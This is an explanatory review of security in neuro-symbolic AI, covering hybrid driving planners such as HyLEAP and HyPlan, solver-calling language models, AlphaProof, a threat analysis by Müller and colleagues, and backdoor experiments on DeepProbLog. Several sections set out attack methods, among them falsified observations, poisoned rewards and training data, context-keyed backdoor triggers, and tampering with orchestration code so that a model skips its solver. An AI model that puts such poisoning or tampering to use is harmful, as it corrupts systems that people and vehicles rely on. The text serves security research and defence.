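Go players can see the whole board, but a driver can't see whether a pedestrian on the kerb intends to cross. Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, the rewards, and what the agent can observe. Since the agent doesn't know the true state, it plans from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A self-driving car might assign 0.7 to "the pedestrian will wait" and 0.3 to "the pedestrian will cross".

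Pusse and Klusch, in *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars*, combined a POMDP planner called IS-DESPOT with a network trained by reinforcement learning. Their system, HyLEAP, drives a simulated car. A separate path planner sets the steering, and IS-DESPOT decides whether to speed up by 5 km/h, hold the speed or slow down by 5 km/h. The car earns 1,000 points for reaching its goal and loses 500 for a near miss and 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian. At each moment HyLEAP works as follows:

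1. The planner starts a tree from the current belief, with branches for the car's possible actions and for what it might observe after each one.
2. It gives each new belief in the tree a lower and an upper bound on the reward still to come. A handwritten formula, based on how soon the car and a pedestrian could collide, supplies the lower bound. The network's estimate serves as the upper bound.
3. It passes the bounds back towards the root and uses them to choose which branch to extend next.
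4. When the bounds at the root are close enough, or time runs out, it takes the action with the highest lower bound and discards the tree.

Suppose that time runs out when slowing down has a lower bound of 300 and an upper bound of 600, and holding the speed has bounds of −800 and 900. The planner slows down because 300 is higher than −800. The upper bound of 900 only made holding the speed worth exploring. The planner may waste time on a branch that the network overestimates, or neglect a good action that the network underestimates. Underestimation is possible because the network's estimate, unlike a true upper bound, can fall below the real value. Neither error directly changes the handwritten lower bound, and this matters in the threat analysis by Müller and colleagues.

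HyLEAP trains one scene at a time. The weights stay fixed while the car drives through a scene, and the system updates them afterwards to lower the loss

L = (R − V)² − Σ π_planner log π_network + λ‖θ‖²

This loss has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's. The total discounted reward R replaces the game's winner, and the planner's policy, which gives a probability for each acceleration, replaces the search probabilities. During training, the car samples its acceleration from this policy. The network learns to predict rewards and to imitate the planner, so tampering with the planner during training could alter the network's weights.

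Pusse and Klusch tested HyLEAP on simulated scenes based on a study of real accidents in Germany. On average, it was no safer than the planner alone. It hit pedestrians in 3.01 percent of test scenes, compared with 2.95 percent for the planner and 3.88 percent for a network alone. The planner also had fewer near misses. But HyLEAP was the safest method in five of the nine accident scenarios. When the car turned left and a pedestrian crossed the side street, for example, it crashed in 4.34 percent of scenes, compared with 5.64 percent for the planner and 10.87 percent for the network.

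The hybrid did better in a later comparison, reported in *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025). On a benchmark of about 23,000 critical scenes, HyLEAP crashed in 13.29 percent of scenes, compared with 18.43 percent for the planner alone and 12.36 percent for HyLEAP's successor, HyPlan. These results measure how the systems cope with difficult pedestrians, not with attackers.

HyPlan also plans faster than HyLEAP, taking 161 milliseconds per decision instead of 226. It saves time partly by letting a confident network cut the search short. In use, its lower bound is

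L = (1 − φ)L₀ + φU

where L₀ is the handwritten bound, U is the network's estimate and φ is a measure of the network's confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose a collision is ten steps away. With a penalty of 1,000 points and a discount of 0.98 per step, L₀ is −1,000 × 0.98¹⁰ = −817. If the network wrongly estimates a reward of 900, the lower bound is −645 at a confidence of 0.1 but 728 at a confidence of 0.9.

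A confident error can therefore make a dangerous action look safe and stop the planner from searching further. To reduce this risk, Pfaffmann and colleagues adjust the network's confidence using its past errors. Without this adjustment, HyPlan was the fastest and least safe variant they tested. An attacker who could raise both the estimate and the confidence might have more influence over HyPlan than over HyLEAP, but Pfaffmann and colleagues did not test attacks.

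HyLEAP and HyPlan are entangled in both training and use, whereas TAMER\*, another planner that Müller and colleagues discuss, is entangled only in training. Its network takes a planning problem, including any deadlines, and produces a function that estimates how promising each state is. The planner uses this function to guide its search. During training, feedback from the planner adjusts the network, but in use information flows only from the network to the planner. In the first published AlphaGo, by contrast, the search and networks formed a loop only in use.

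### Language models that call a solver

A language model, a large network trained to predict text, can also work with an exact solver. In the simplest form, as in Logic-LM, the model only translates the question for the solver. Suppose the question is: "Every stop sign is red. The sign ahead is white. Is it a stop sign?" The model might write:

- For every x, if Stop(x) then Red(x).
- Not Red(a).
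- Question: Stop(a)?

The solver assumes Stop(a), derives Red(a), finds a contradiction with the second line and returns "no". Its reasoning is exact, but its answer depends on the translation. If the model reversed the first formula to "if Red(x) then Stop(x)", the solver could validly prove that a red no-entry sign is a stop sign.

This is a sequential system, in which the neural module calls the symbolic one once. A designer could add a loop by returning the solver's error messages to the model and asking for corrected formulas. The system would then be entangled in use, but the model's weights would stay the same however many times it called the solver. The system is entangled in training only if the solver's results help determine the weights, so that a solver with different rules would have produced a different trained network. This is not the case for a ready-made language model that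 merely calls a solver. An attacker who corrupted such a solver could falsify answers, but the system would work normally again once someone restored the original solver.

### Training against a proof checker

Proof assistants check proofs exactly, so a network can be trained on their verdicts. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, lets a user write a mathematical statement in a formal language and prove it by applying small programs called tactics. To prove "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true", one tactic assumes that P and Q are true, and another splits the conclusion into two goals, Q and P, which both follow from the assumption. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof.

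Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean. It adapts AlphaZero's method, replacing board positions with the current assumptions and goals, and moves with tactics. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search tries the suggestions in Lean, discards invalid ones and explores the most promising results.

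AlphaProof assigns each tactic a reward of −1, so the total reward from any point is minus the number of steps left. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. If one part needs two steps and the other seven, the value is −7. The search converts an estimate of n remaining steps into a score of γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.9, the two parts score 0.9 and 0.53. Since both parts need proofs, the search gives priority to the one that looks harder.

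AlphaProof's training had several stages:

1. The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) of code and mathematics.
2. It then learned from about 300,000 examples of tactics in human-written Lean proofs.
3. A separate language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem.
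4. AlphaProof repeatedly tried to prove or disprove these statements. The system kept the proofs and disproofs that Lean verified, discarded failed attempts, and trained the network on the successes, mixed with some human-written examples.

The translations were often wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the translating model's first attempt was correct 60 percent of the time. But even a mistranslated statement can provide useful practice, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it.

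Because Lean supplies the labels, the last stage of AlphaProof's training has some protection against data poisoning. An attacker who inserted statements into the training set could influence what the network practised on, but could not attach false labels to them. This protection doesn't extend to the text used in the first stage, where an attacker might plant misleading material. The network's bad suggestions could then waste time or prevent AlphaProof from finding a proof, but they could not make a sound checker accept an invalid proof. If the checker had a flaw, training could reward the network for exploiting it.

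When AlphaProof works on one part of a split goal, the search environment temporarily closes the other parts with a special axiom that accepts them without proof. A finished proof that relied on this axiom would be invalid, so Hubert and colleagues run every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and check that it uses only Lean's three commonly accepted axioms.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and their combined score reached silver-medal level. Human experts translated the problems into Lean, so the result doesn't measure how reliably the whole process would work starting from ordinary language.

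*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that, among newer provers, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad by combining a proof-search model and tree search with informal reasoning. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results do not show how tightly a system is coupled, because an agent with fixed weights can also call Lean many times during a proof. Seed-Prover's developers, however, did train it to call tools. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a closer link between checker and learner, in which the learner receives rewards from Lean for individual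 tactics.

AlphaProof can also continue training while in use. For a hard problem, a language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trains on these alongside the original, and each verified proof or disproof updates its weights. On a set of past Olympiad problems, a search using 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips solved 43.7 percent. Training on variants, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, raised this to 58.3 percent. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions at the 2024 Olympiad took two to three days of such training.

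AlphaProof can train on variants of a problem it is given, whereas Müller and colleagues assume that the weights stay fixed in use. Someone who submits a problem therefore influences what the network trains on next. Since this method can train one network on several problems at once, a person could in principle submit a problem whose variants made the network worse at solving someone else's problem. Hubert and colleagues did not test this. As long as Lean is sound, the likely harm would be a failure to find a proof rather than a false proof.

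## Threat analyses made on paper

Security engineers often analyse a system before anyone attacks it. They list its parts, ask what an attacker could change or copy in each one, and reason through the consequences. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody has thought to test, but it can't show how often an attack would succeed.

The 2022 study by Müller and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is one such analysis, written for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Its main question, according to DFKI's project page, *BSI_SiKI2*, is how far, and under what conditions, hybrid methods might be more secure than purely non-symbolic ones. Earlier security research had mostly ignored this question. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), which covers attacks on neural networks and defences against them, mentions hybrids but excludes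 them, and treats symbolic AI as ordinary IT.

### Six attack patterns

Müller and colleagues sorted hybrid methods into four families by what the neural and symbolic modules do for each other. For each family, they drew diagrams of how data and symbols move between the modules, picked an example system, and worked through possible attacks on it. They described the main attacks with a template based on one that a US cybersecurity agency uses for general software. The template covers how an attack works, the attacker's goal, the skills and resources required, and how to prevent the attack.

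The analysis assumes that every hybrid has an interface through which someone can read or change the input, output and model of both modules. The neural module's model is its weights. The symbolic module's model is whatever it reasons from, such as rules, a map or a half-built plan. An attacker can manipulate or steal a model, an input or an output, which gives six patterns. In the self-driving car, they might look like this:

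| Target | Manipulation | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Changing the sign recogniser's weights, or rewriting the rule about stop signs | Copying the weights or the rules |
| Input | Putting a sticker on a sign, or a false junction on the map | Copying the training photographs or the map data |
| Output | Replacing the command to brake before it reaches the brakes | Recording the car's decisions in order to imitate it |

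Each pattern has a sequential and an entangled version, because in an entangled system a change to one module can feed back and affect that same module.

Müller and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect manipulation. In direct manipulation, the attacker changes a module's own model or its external input. In indirect manipulation, the attacker changes one module's behaviour by tampering with the other. For example, editing the sign recogniser's weights manipulates the network directly, while rewriting a traffic rule during training, so that the network learns the wrong labels, manipulates it indirectly. The rules can also be manipulated indirectly, as when a sticker makes the network pass them a false symbol.

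The study assumes an interface that gives the attacker access to almost everything, so it shows the consequences of a change better than the likelihood that anyone would make it. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that no existing hybrid offers a secured interface of this kind. They also call the attacks on their application examples mostly hypothetical, because researchers have published so little on the security of symbolic AI. They mainly recommend authentication, encryption and trusted data sources, which could keep an intruder away from the rules but would not stop anyone from putting a sticker on a sign.

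### Falsified observations in HyLEAP

The study's most detailed example is HyLEAP, a simulated driving system in which a network's estimates guide a planner's search. The planner receives the car's position, speed and direction, the positions of pedestrians, and a cost map showing where the car should avoid driving. An attacker who can alter these observations might delete a pedestrian or mark the pavement as free to drive on. Müller and colleagues note that the attacker needs to do nothing more, because the system then spreads the error.

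During training, it spreads as follows:

1. The planner builds its tree of possible futures around a street with no pedestrian.
2. It sends descriptions of those futures to the network, which gets its view of the street only from the planner.
3. The planner's policy favours driving on, and the loss trains the network to imitate that policy.
4. The network finishes training with practice on the altered scenes instead of the dangerous ones that the designers intended.

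Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of one third to each of the three accelerations. In the true scene, the planner would assign a probability of 0.8 to slowing down. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for slowing down would then be 0.33 − 0.8 = −0.47, so training would raise that score. With the pedestrian deleted, the planner might assign a probability of only 0.1 to slowing down. The slope would then be 0.33 − 0.1 = 0.23, so training would lower the score.

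This does not necessarily teach the network to drive recklessly. The street also looks empty in the network's input, so driving on is a reasonable response, and the network may just get too little training with pedestrians. If the attacker leaves the rewards alone, the simulated car may hit the hidden pedestrian and lose 1,000 points. The network would then learn to predict low rewards on streets that look empty, while still learning to imitate a planner that drives on. Moving the pedestrian a few metres might do more harm than deleting them, because the network would learn wrong responses to pedestrians that do appear in its input. Müller and colleagues do not examine these effects, and only an experiment could show which is strongest.

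The same attack works once the car is in use, without changing the network's weights. The planner treats the street as empty, so the car keeps driving.

### Whether the lower bound limits the damage

In another attack on HyLEAP, an attacker changes the training rewards so that the car earns points for crashing. The network then learns to overrate dangerous actions. Müller and colleagues argue that the planner would limit the harm, because it chooses actions by the lower bounds from its handwritten formula, and the network supplies only the upper bounds. They therefore expect the car to drive cautiously and less efficiently but still avoid collisions, unless the attacker also changes the formula.

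Elsewhere, the study says that false estimates from the network can misguide the planner's search and lead it to choose a worse action. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the planner's lower bounds improve as it explores, and the network influences what it explores.

For example, suppose a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. The formula initially gives a lower bound of −100 for holding speed and −300 for slowing down, because a slower car spends longer in the pedestrian's path. If the planner searched a few steps further, it would find that the car can slow down and then stop in time, which would raise the lower bound for slowing down to 500.

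| | Upper bound for slowing down | Upper bound for holding the speed | Branch the planner explores | Final lower bounds (slow down, hold) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 600 | 200 | Slowing down | 500, −100 | Slow down |
| Corrupted network | −250 | 900 | Holding the speed | −300, −100 | Hold the speed |

The corrupted network has not changed the formula, but it has kept the planner from establishing that slowing down is safe. If the formula's lower bounds are correct, they still limit the damage, because holding the speed is worth at least −100 however bad the network's estimates are. But this protection is only as strong as the bounds the formula can guarantee with little useful search.

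Müller and colleagues claim that the corrupted system would be no less safe than the planner alone "with equal lower and upper bound evaluation heuristics". This could mean a planner whose upper and lower bounds are the same. HyLEAP stops searching once the bounds are close enough, so such a planner would have almost no reason to search, and matching its safety would be a modest achievement. If they mean an ordinary planner with a sound upper bound of its own, the example contradicts the claim, because that planner would have explored slowing down. In either case, the promise of driving without collisions is too strong, because both HyLEAP and the planner alone hit pedestrians in about 3 percent of scenes in Pusse and Klusch's tests, which involved no attacks.

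The lower bound also does not protect against falsified observations. The formula depends on how soon the car could hit a pedestrian, so an attacker who removes the pedestrian from the observations raises the lower bound for driving on. The argument no longer applies to HyPlan, HyLEAP's successor, because HyPlan mixes the network's estimate into the lower bound.

In their summary, Müller and colleagues conclude that the symbolic module in systems like HyLEAP neither detects nor mitigates attacks on the network. This conclusion fits the example better than their argument about the lower bound does. Training HyLEAP on altered rewards and counting the crashes would be a direct test. An undated BSI notice, *Cybersicherheitsaspekte im neuroexpliziten KI-System HyLEAP*, invites students to write a master's thesis on HyLEAP's cybersecurity and lists Klusch, one of the system's designers, as a contact.

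### Verdicts on four families of hybrids

Müller and colleagues reached a separate verdict on each family:

| Family | How the modules work together | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning intermediate abstractions | A network supplies symbols or estimates to a reasoner or planner, which produces the answer | HyLEAP, AlphaGo, TAMER\* | No more robust than a network alone, although targeted attacks take more effort |
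| Informed learning with prior knowledge | A symbolic module guides a network, which produces the answer | CriSGen, restraining bolts | Much the same; developers must protect the link between the modules |
| Learning logical representations | Developers convert a knowledge base into a form that a network can learn from | Graph neural networks, logic tensor networks | An attacker can manipulate both modules directly and indirectly, and the network will learn false knowledge without any warning |
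| Rational reconstruction | A symbolic module explains or checks the answers of a network | Rules that check an object recogniser | Apparently more robust than the other three |

CriSGen, which generates dangerous traffic scenes for a simulated car to practise on, shows why the link between modules matters. It consists of several programs that exchange files and remote calls. One program computes mathematical constraints that describe the dangerous scenes. Müller and colleagues point out that someone with access to the shared files could replace those constraints with ones that are correctly written but useless. If an attacker changed the dangerous delays in the earlier example from 1–3 seconds to 5–7 seconds, the car would always have passed before the pedestrian stepped out. CriSGen would keep producing scenes and the car would keep handling them well, so nothing would appear wrong.

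Müller and colleagues suggest combining CriSGen's programs into one, which would leave fewer links to attack. But the driving simulator usually has to remain separate, so its connection to the other modules would still need protection.

The verdict on the third family depends on a questionable classification. Müller and colleagues treat logic tensor networks as sequential because knowledge flows from the rules into the network. But during training the network's outputs also go back to the rules, which makes the system entangled by the study's own definition. An analysis that follows information in only one direction could miss some of an attack's effects.

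The favourable verdict on the fourth family relies partly on work by Yang and colleagues (2022), who used logical rules about scenes to detect altered images. If an attack makes a network label a train as a cat, for example, the rules can flag the error because cats don't have doors or hover above railway tracks. Müller and colleagues argue that if such a check fails, the system is no worse off than a network without one. The only exception they can conceive of is an attacker who alters the check to hide an attack on the network.

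An example from Müller and colleagues shows another exception. They imagine a car that uses a network to recognise objects and then checks the results against rules about how light falls on solid shapes. An intruder adds a false rule and places a specially made object by the road to match it. The network's results are correct but now fail the check, and the car may pull over for no reason. If the symbolic module can influence the network, they write, the car might even drive past a stop sign at 50 km/h. A car without the check would not have had either problem. A symbolic check can therefore catch attacks on the network while giving attackers a new target, and whether the benefit outweighs the added risk depends on what the car does when the two modules' results conflict.

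### Hypotheses about hybrids in general

Müller and colleagues conclude that hybrids are "potentially more or at least not less resilient" than neural networks alone but have a broader attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker could interfere. They offer most of their conclusions as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

Coupling two modules almost automatically broadens the attack surface, since two modules and a link between them have more parts than one module. But the number of parts doesn't determine how much the risk increases. If an attacker can reach only a car's camera, an unprotected file inside the planner makes no difference. The extra parts matter most when different people control them, such as when one company trains the network and another maintains the map.

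A second hypothesis is that hybrids demand more knowledge from the attacker. To make HyLEAP take one particular wrong action, someone would have to understand the planner, the network and how they exchange information. Müller and colleagues consider this an inherent form of protection, but they also identify several ways around it:

- An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can make changes by trial and error.
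- An attacker can submit inputs and study the outputs without knowing how the system works.
- Developers often reuse standard models, so an attacker may be able to guess the design.
- Some rules, such as those about light, are the same in many systems.

Backdoor attacks may not require much knowledge either. In the experiments by Corallo and colleagues, the attacker alters some training images and their labels without knowing the network's architecture or weights or having access to the rules. Expertise may also be getting easier to obtain. The 2026 version of *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity*, by Hakim, Adil and colleagues, reports that autonomous attack systems already have notable success exploiting previously unknown software flaws, at much lower cost than before. Where complexity is the main obstacle to an attack, it will probably become less of an obstacle as such systems improve.

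Müller and colleagues also expect symbolic modules to resist gradient-based attacks, because most symbolic programs have no gradients. This is reasonable for an ordinary planner or rule engine, but DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks provide gradients through the rules. An attacker with a copy of such a system could use them to calculate how each pixel of an input image affects the final conclusion.

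The most promising hypothesis is that the symbolic module could detect attacks by checking the network's output against other knowledge. Suppose a sticker makes a network read a speed limit sign on a motorway as a stop sign. With a rule that motorways don't have stop signs, the module could reject the label and raise an alarm. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that hybrids did not yet include this kind of check in 2022, although some designs were moving towards it. The check would work only when the false label is implausible. At an ordinary junction, a priority-road sign is as believable as a stop sign, so mistaking one for the other would not violate any rule.

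The form of the knowledge base also affects security. In a logic without special safeguards, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an attacker who inserts one can make the reasoner answer "yes" to any question. Developers can use logics that tolerate contradictions, but Müller and colleagues think this would make attacks harder to detect. They see a similar trade-off in readable rules, which help defenders notice tampering but also help intruders decide what to change. Some programs convert their rules into a standard form that is faster to process but much harder to read, which makes tampering difficult to spot.

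Their last main hypothesis is that investigators will struggle to find the corrupted part of a hybrid. If HyLEAP fails to slow down for a pedestrian, the planner may have received a false observation, the network may have overrated the chosen action, or someone may have altered a value passed between them. All three would produce the same behaviour. Müller and colleagues call for tests that can distinguish these cases. They consider such tests necessary for certifying hybrids under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security.

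An investigator could start by giving each module a recorded scene with a known answer, then compare what one module sent with what the other received. This requires good records, but HyLEAP discards its search tree after every decision. Repair is also harder when training has entangled the modules. If a false rule has corrupted the network, the investigator must both correct the rule and replace the network, because the old weights will still reflect the false rule and training a new network with it will recreate the fault.

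### Measuring the effect of coupling

Several of these hypotheses are based on an analogy with safety. Müller and colleagues suggest that a method that handles natural disturbances well, such as snow on a sign, should also be harder to attack. They present this as an open question in their introduction and warn that a robustness test cannot replace a security check, but in their closing summary they write that "we can assume" it and omit the warning.

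Corallo and colleagues reject the inference because an attacker, unlike noise, can deliberately exploit a system's internal structure. Agiollo and Omicini raise a related objection in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2023), which found that researchers use "robustness" for several different properties of hybrids, including good performance on unusual inputs, consistent predictions and resistance to small changes in the input. A hybrid can do well on unusual inputs and still fail after a tiny change to an input. A report of better robustness may therefore be no evidence of resistance to evasion attacks.

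Agiollo and Omicini started from the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI and adapted each one to hybrids. For robustness, they argue that researchers should measure how the interaction between the two modules affects the stability of the whole system. Rules may be easy to verify on their own, but this doesn't guarantee that a network trained with them will be equally reliable. They propose three measurements that did not yet exist:

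- the share of the symbolic knowledge that the trained network has correctly absorbed
- how stable the system remains when some of that knowledge is wrong
- how much its performance changes when developers express the same knowledge in a different but equivalent way

The second measurement would come close to testing indirect manipulation. For example, researchers could train a sign recogniser with 20 correct rules, train it again with one rule reversed, and compare the two networks on the same photographs. A fall in accuracy from 95 to 94 percent would mean the false rule had done little damage, while a fall to 60 percent would make protecting the knowledge base as important as protecting the training data. Agiollo and Omicini had imperfect knowledge in mind, so a security test would also need to look for the rule whose reversal does the most harm. The third measurement would show whether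 an attacker could exploit the wording of rules, which the sensitivity of fuzzy penalties suggests is possible.

Agiollo and Omicini also recommend measuring how far the training data and the symbolic knowledge overlap. If the two contradict each other, training may go wrong, and if they contain exactly the same information, the rules add nothing. Agiollo and Omicini do not make this point, but some overlap could be useful for security because a false rule is easier to notice when the data provide evidence against it.

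Agiollo and Omicini suggest combining specialised measurements into an overall trust score, with weights that depend on the application. This may help buyers compare products, but an average can hide a serious weakness. An attacker needs only one weakness, so a car that scores very well on its neural network but poorly on its knowledge base may still be easy to attack.

Parmar, whose work Corallo and colleagues summarise, divides the attack surface of a hybrid into five layers: neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data. These layers describe where an attack takes place, whereas Müller and colleagues' six patterns describe what an attacker does to a module's model, input or output. The orchestration layer is a useful addition for systems built on language models. It usually means the code that decides which component runs next and what information it receives.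 If someone altered that code so that a language model's answers skipped the solver, the system would give unchecked answers even if the model and the solver were both sound. Corallo and colleagues note that neither Parmar nor Agiollo and Omicini tested how established hybrids behave when someone attacks their training.

### How little of the literature tests security

Reviews of the field suggest that such tests are rare. Michel-Delétie and Sarker set out to review several aspects of trustworthiness in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*. A referee for the journal Neurosymbolic AI objected that the manuscript was really about interpretability and barely discussed robustness, fairness, privacy and safety. For the last three, the manuscript mentioned only one paper, which was about fairness. In their reply, available from the journal, the authors said they had changed the title and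 clarified the focus on interpretability.

The review is weaker evidence about robustness. Michel--Delétie and Sarker excluded studies that were mainly about robustness, because they considered it too closely connected with accuracy, and they searched only conference proceedings. The small number of robustness papers in the review therefore doesn't show how many existed.

Hakim and colleagues' survey covers work up to April 2026 and concentrates on cybersecurity. They screened 347 papers and kept 103, classifying 22 as work on deeply integrated hybrids, 55 as work on hybrids with looser but meaningful interaction, and 26 as non-hybrid comparisons. The papers use AI for tasks such as detecting intruders, analysing malware and finding software vulnerabilities. The survey's six research questions cover the capabilities, offensive uses, deployment, evaluation and future of these systems, and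 how people work with them. None covers how an attacker could corrupt the hybrids themselves, which matters to a company that relies on one to detect intruders.

Müller and colleagues recommended building an experimental system for testing specific attacks against both modules. Almost four years later, in September 2026, Corallo and colleagues described their experiments as the first systematic evaluation of backdoor attacks on neuro-symbolic systems.

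## Mathematical results on what rules can block and what can be verified

Some limits on an attacker follow from the rules alone, so anyone who has the rules can calculate them without training or attacking a system. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the network and can make it output any concept. The whole system will still give the answer they want only if the rules derive it from one of those concepts, and sometimes no concept leads to that answer.

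### Reachability

Corallo and colleagues turned this idea into a number, called reachability, to explain the results of their backdoor experiments on DeepProbLog. In their arithmetic tasks, the network classifies an image of one handwritten digit, which the attacker can alter. The program receives the other digit as a plain number, called the context, which the attacker can't alter. If z is the digit that the network reports, c is the context and K(z, c) is the answer that the rules derive, the reachability of a target answer t is

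R(t) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = t]

where the probability is over the contexts. To calculate it, choose a digit for the attacker to force on the network and find the share of contexts in which the rules then produce the target. Do this for all ten digits and keep the largest share.

Suppose that every context from 0 to 9 is equally likely:

- If the program multiplies and the target is 0, the attacker forces a 0. Every context then gives a product of 0, so the reachability is 1.
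- If the program multiplies and the target is 24, the attacker can force a 3, 4, 6 or 8. Each works in only one context (a 3 needs an 8, for example), so the reachability is 0.1.
- If the program multiplies and the target is 13, the reachability is 0, because no two digits have a product of 13.
- If the program adds and the target is 9, any forced digit works in exactly one context (a 2 needs a 7), so the reachability is 0.1.

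Corallo and colleagues attribute 13's reachability of zero to its being a prime number, but its size matters too. The prime 7 has a reachability of 0.1, because 7 × 1 = 7.

If the trigger makes the network report the same concept every time, the targeted attack success rate cannot be higher than the reachability. Reachability has to be calculated over the cases that count towards the success rate, since some contexts may be more common than others. In another of the tasks, the network classifies a picture of a garment, the context is a second garment, and the rules require the two to suit the same season and go on different parts of the body. A T-shirt is compatible with four of the ten possible contexts, so an attacker who assumed that all ten were equally common would estimate a reachability of 0.4. The true figure is 0.605, because those four contexts make up about 60 percent of the cases.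 The measured success rate was higher than 0.4, so the simpler estimate is not an upper limit.

In the driving task, the network supplies all 21 concepts and there is no separate context, so the reachability of a set of actions is 1 if any combination of concepts leads to it and 0 otherwise. "Drive forward and stop" has a reachability of 0 because the rules never derive both actions. "Drive forward" has a reachability of 1, although driving forward at a red light is far more dangerous than an impossible command. The rules block contradictions, but an attacker may want other outputs.

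### An attacker who can see the context

Corallo and colleagues describe reachability as a sound upper bound for any attack, but this holds only if the attacker forces one fixed concept. The measured success rates support that assumption for ordinary triggers. For a product of 24, the rates in the four workable contexts add up to 0.98, close to the total of 1 expected if the attack forces a single digit in each trained network.

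An attacker who sees the context and can force a different digit each time has a higher limit. They succeed whenever any digit at all would lead to the target:

R*(t) = Pr[K(z, c) = t for at least one z]

For a sum of 9, the attacker forces 9 − c, which is always a digit, so the limit rises from 0.1 to 1. For a sum of 13, 13 − c is a digit only for the six contexts from 4 to 9, so the limit is 0.6. A product of 13 is still impossible.

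| Task and target | One fixed digit | A different digit for each context |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition, 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Addition, 13 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

This kind of attacker is plausible, though Corallo and colleagues did not test it. Someone who supplies training data could plant ten triggers, such as squares in ten colours, and assign a digit to each colour. They would label each poisoned example with the sum of the context and the digit for its colour, so the labels would never conflict with the rules. Later, they would choose the square to suit the context. An evasion attack would need less preparation, because attackers often compute a new change for each image.

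The low reachability of addition therefore limits one kind of backdoor, whereas no attacker can obtain a product of 13 without changing the rules or the context. Addition offers no protection against untargeted attacks, since every wrong digit gives a wrong sum. Multiplication protects against them only when the context is 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the digit.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

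Reachability describes which answers the rules allow, but not whether the network's concepts mean what their names suggest. The network that read every digit as 0 satisfied its rule with the wrong concepts, without any attack. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* gave an early account of such reasoning shortcuts, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defined them mathematically as unintended solutions that fit the training labels as well as the intended one.

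Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with images of two bits. The label is the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Correct answer | Bits the network reports | Answer from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
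| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every concept is wrong and every answer is right. More training examples would not help, because the table already covers every possible input.

The number of shortcuts depends on what the network can learn. A network that processes both bits together could learn any of 4⁴ = 256 mappings from the true pair to a reported pair. The answers stay correct as long as it reports equal bits for equal bits and different bits for different bits. That leaves two choices for each of the four pairs, or 2⁴ = 16 mappings, of which one is intended and 15 are shortcuts. If the designers make the network process each bit separately with the same function, it can only keep the bits, flip them, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two give wrong answers, so flipping the bits is the only shortcut.

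In general, if g is a true combination of concepts and α(g) is the combination that the network reports, the number of shortcuts is

(number of mappings α with K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The 1 is the intended mapping, α(g) = g. The count covers networks that always report the same combination for a given true combination. Designers can lower the count by changing the rules, the training examples, the training objective or the mappings the network can learn.

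The choice of training examples can greatly affect how many shortcuts are possible. Marconato and colleagues consider an addition task with two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so a network that reads the digits separately could fit both examples in 60 ways, 59 of them shortcuts. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes all 59, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5 and the other digits then follow from the remaining sums.

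A second task can also help, though less in this case than Marconato and colleagues suggest. Training on the products 20 and 6 as well as the two sums still leaves three shortcuts, whereas they state that it leaves only the intended reading. The network can swap 4 and 5, which still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20, swap 2 and 3, which still gives a sum of 5 and a product of 6, or make both swaps.

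*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) also counts it as a shortcut when a system behaves like the sign recogniser that satisfied an "if" rule by never reporting a stop sign.

### When correct answers guarantee correct concepts

If the count is zero, a system like DeepProbLog that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts, at least for the combinations in its training data. According to Marconato and colleagues, this theorem assumes complete rules, unlimited data and concepts that the image fully determines. It also requires that a network that splits its probability between concepts leading to different answers be less certain of its answer than one that puts all its probability on either. DeepProbLog meets this requirement, but some fuzzy logics do not.

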